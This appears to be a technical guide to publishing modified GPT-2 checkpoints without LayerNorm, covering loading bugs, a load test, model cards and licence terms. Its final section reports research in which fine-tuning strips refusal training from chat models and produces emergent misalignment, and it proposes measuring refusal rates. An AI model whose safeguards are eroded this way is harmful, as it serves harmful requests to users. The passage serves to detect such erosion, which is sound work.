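According to *Model Card for schaeff/gpt2-xl_LNFree800*, users can replace every LayerNorm block, including the final one, with an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This works in the card's example because TransformerLens first folds the final block's scale and bias into a separate unembedding matrix. In the standard GPT-2 software, the same replacement would discard that scale and bias, assuming Baroni and colleagues packaged XL the way Apollo Research packaged the small model.

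### How loading can bring the LayerNorm back

The epsilon is in the configuration file and the scale is in the weights file. Any software that reads the weights but supplies its own epsilon switches LayerNorm back on. TransformerLens does this, so Apollo Research's loading code resets the epsilon to $10^{12}$ afterwards.

The alternative is to divide the scale by a million, restore the usual epsilon, and then replace each block with an identity function. If a user forgets the replacement, each block acts as an ordinary LayerNorm. The table shows what a block inside the model returns in each case, for inputs with standard deviations of 10 and 20.

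| State of the block | Epsilon | Scale | Output for 10 | Output for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $10^{12}$ | $10^6$ | 10 | 20 |
| Epsilon overwritten | $10^{-5}$ | $10^6$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scale restored, block not swapped | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity function | None | None | 10 | 20 |

An output of a million should produce obvious nonsense. An output of 1 is more dangerous because the model runs without an error but predicts badly, and a user could wrongly attribute the poor predictions to the removal of LayerNorm.

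The example code for XL has two further problems. It passes TransformerLens the name `gpt2`, which refers to the 12-block GPT-2 Small, but XL has 48 blocks, so the right name is presumably `gpt2-xl`. It also omits a line that Apollo Research added to its own card after a user pointed out that it was needed. The line marks the model as having no normalisation, so that TransformerLens's function for applying LayerNorm to each component's output still works. Direct logit attribution, the method that gains most from this checkpoint, commonly uses that function.

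The control needs different loading code from the modified model. *Model Card for schaeff/gpt2-xl_vanilla800* gives one line of code that loads it with the standard GPT-2 class. A script that loads both models and strips the LayerNorm from each would break the control and make the modified model look far better than it is.

### A load test

The example code published with the 2024 model feeds four arbitrary tokens to the Hugging Face and TransformerLens versions and compares the logits. This catches many errors, but the two versions would also agree if LayerNorm were active in both. A fuller test has five steps:

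1. Run the original GPT-2 in both libraries at 32-bit precision, on a few hundred tokens that include an end-of-text token. Record the largest difference in log-probability. This is the normal rounding error. Raw logits are less suitable, because some loading options shift them all by the same amount.
2. Do the same with the modified model. The largest difference should be about as small.
3. Feed each LayerNorm block $f$ a vector $x$ whose entries average zero, then $2x$, then a vector of zeros. If the block is inactive, $f(2x)-f(0)$ is twice $f(x)-f(0)$. For $x=(3,-3)$, a disabled block returns $(3,-3)$ and then $(6,-6)$, while a working one returns $(1,-1)$ both times. Subtracting $f(0)$ removes the bias in the final block.
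4. Repeat the third step on the matched control, where doubling the input should leave the output almost unchanged. If it doubles there too, the loader has disabled the control's LayerNorms or the test is faulty.
5. Calculate the loss on the published evaluation text and compare it with the card.

The third step takes seconds, since GPT-2 Small has 25 blocks to check and GPT-2 XL has 97. A team can put the whole test in the repository as a script and list the library versions it used. The versions matter for TransformerLens because its defaults have changed.

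### Releases that need their own code

A GPT-2 with LayerNorm disabled can still be published as a standard GPT-2, but most other alterations don't match any standard model. OpenAI's downloadable sparse model, for example, comes with its own model and tokenizer code. The user loads both by setting `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets the library download Python files from the repository and run them.

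A checkpoint that requires custom code won't load without it, which keeps users from unknowingly running the wrong model. Standard software, by contrast, will run the LayerNorm-free weights with LayerNorm switched on. But users have to trust the custom code to run safely on their computers, and a later version of the library may break it. Loading a fixed revision at least ensures that the code doesn't change after someone has read it. Gated attention adds no weights, so custom code would be the only protection against a loader that reopens every closed link.

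Small releases often have less documentation. The card for *no_topk*, a weight-sparse model from asher577, lists its size, sparsity, dataset, tokenizer and number of training tokens, but lacks the metadata block that Hugging Face uses to display the licence and link a model to its source. One Deep Ignorance model has metadata, but it lists the model as its own source, so the site can't show where the model came from.

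### What the model card should contain

Users see the model card when they open a repository. The card for GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm explains the epsilon trick, gives loading code and lists the losses of all twelve models, but has no section on intended use or known failures. It gives a loss of 130.2197 on the Pile, with the median and percentiles in a footnote, but readers have to find the paper to learn what goes wrong.

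A fuller card for the same model could read as follows.

| Section | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Research on how a GPT-2-sized language model works, especially by exact direct logit attribution. Not for deployment. |
| What changed | 800 steps of fine-tuning on OpenWebText replaced all 97 LayerNorms with fixed linear maps. An auxiliary loss evened out the size of the residual stream across positions. |
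| Source and control | `openai-community/gpt2-xl`, with its revision. The control is `gpt2-xl_vanilla800`, which trained for as many steps but without the auxiliary loss. |
| Measured cost | Loss on the filtered Pile: 2.3992, against 2.3739 for the original and 2.3821 for the control. Nobody has reported the KL divergence from the original. |
| Known failures | Extreme losses on 3 of 10,000 unfiltered Pile sequences, starting after line breaks, at tabs and other formatting characters. Overflow in 16-bit format. |
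| Changed mechanisms | Confidence neurons have no effect. First-token vectors are no longer unusually long. In GPT-2 Medium, fewer heads act as attention sinks. |
| Unsupported claims | That a circuit found here also exists in the original. That the original works without LayerNorm. That attribution patching is more accurate here. |
| Loading | Tested code for each library, library versions and the load test. |

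Every reported drop in performance needs a named baseline. In the post *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a table lists GPT-2 Large losses only for the control and the modified model, but the "[+0.0812]" beside the modified model's loss is the difference from the original model's loss.

### What the source model's licence requires

A modified checkpoint is a derivative of its source model, so the source's licence applies to its release. OpenAI published GPT-2 under a lightly modified MIT licence. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy for OpenAI's newer open models. Meta and Google wrote their own terms, with more conditions, for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

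| Licence | Name of the derivative | What to include | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's modified MIT | No rule | Copyright and permission notice | None, though OpenAI asks for responsible use |
| Apache 2.0 | No rule, but no trademark rights beyond describing the origin | Licence text, existing notices, and a notice in each changed file | None in the licence itself |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Must begin with "Llama" | Licence text, Meta's attribution notice, and "Built with Llama" on a related page | Meta's acceptable use policy |
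| Gemma Terms of Use | No rule | The terms, Google's notice file, and a notice in each changed file | Google's prohibited use policy, which the publisher must pass on as a binding condition |

Meta's terms would allow the name `Llama-3.1-8B_LNFree` but not `LNFree-Llama-3.1-8B`. A weights file can also include a notice of changes, because the common safetensors format allows text in its header.

Training new weights doesn't necessarily avoid these conditions. Meta's naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, and Google's definition of a derivative includes models trained to imitate Gemma. A weight-sparse companion trained to match either model's predictions would probably be covered. Terms change between versions, so the team should read the licence that came with its exact source revision and put a copy in the repository.

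### Retesting refusals in chat models

Unlike GPT-2, most chat models have been trained to refuse some requests, and fine-tuning can accidentally weaken that training. Web text contains few refusals, so a model that stops refusing will have almost the same loss on it, and comparing losses on web text won't reveal the change.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary instruction data also weakened safeguards, though less. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides more recent evidence, from emergent misalignment in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. None of this research removed a component from the model, so the size of the effect in a checkpoint modified that way is unknown.

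A team can measure any loss of refusals by giving the source model, the control and the modified model the same harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. If the source refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests, the control 150 and the modified model 145, fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss. Adding some of the source model's own chat replies to the training data might then restore the refusals. If the control instead refuses 188, the alteration is the more likely cause.

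The team should sample several answers to each request, because a change in the model's confidence can alter how often it refuses a borderline request even when its most likely answer stays the same. If the modification includes a part that users can switch off, such as an SAE, the team should test the model with and without it. The model card should list the refusal rates for all three models next to the losses.
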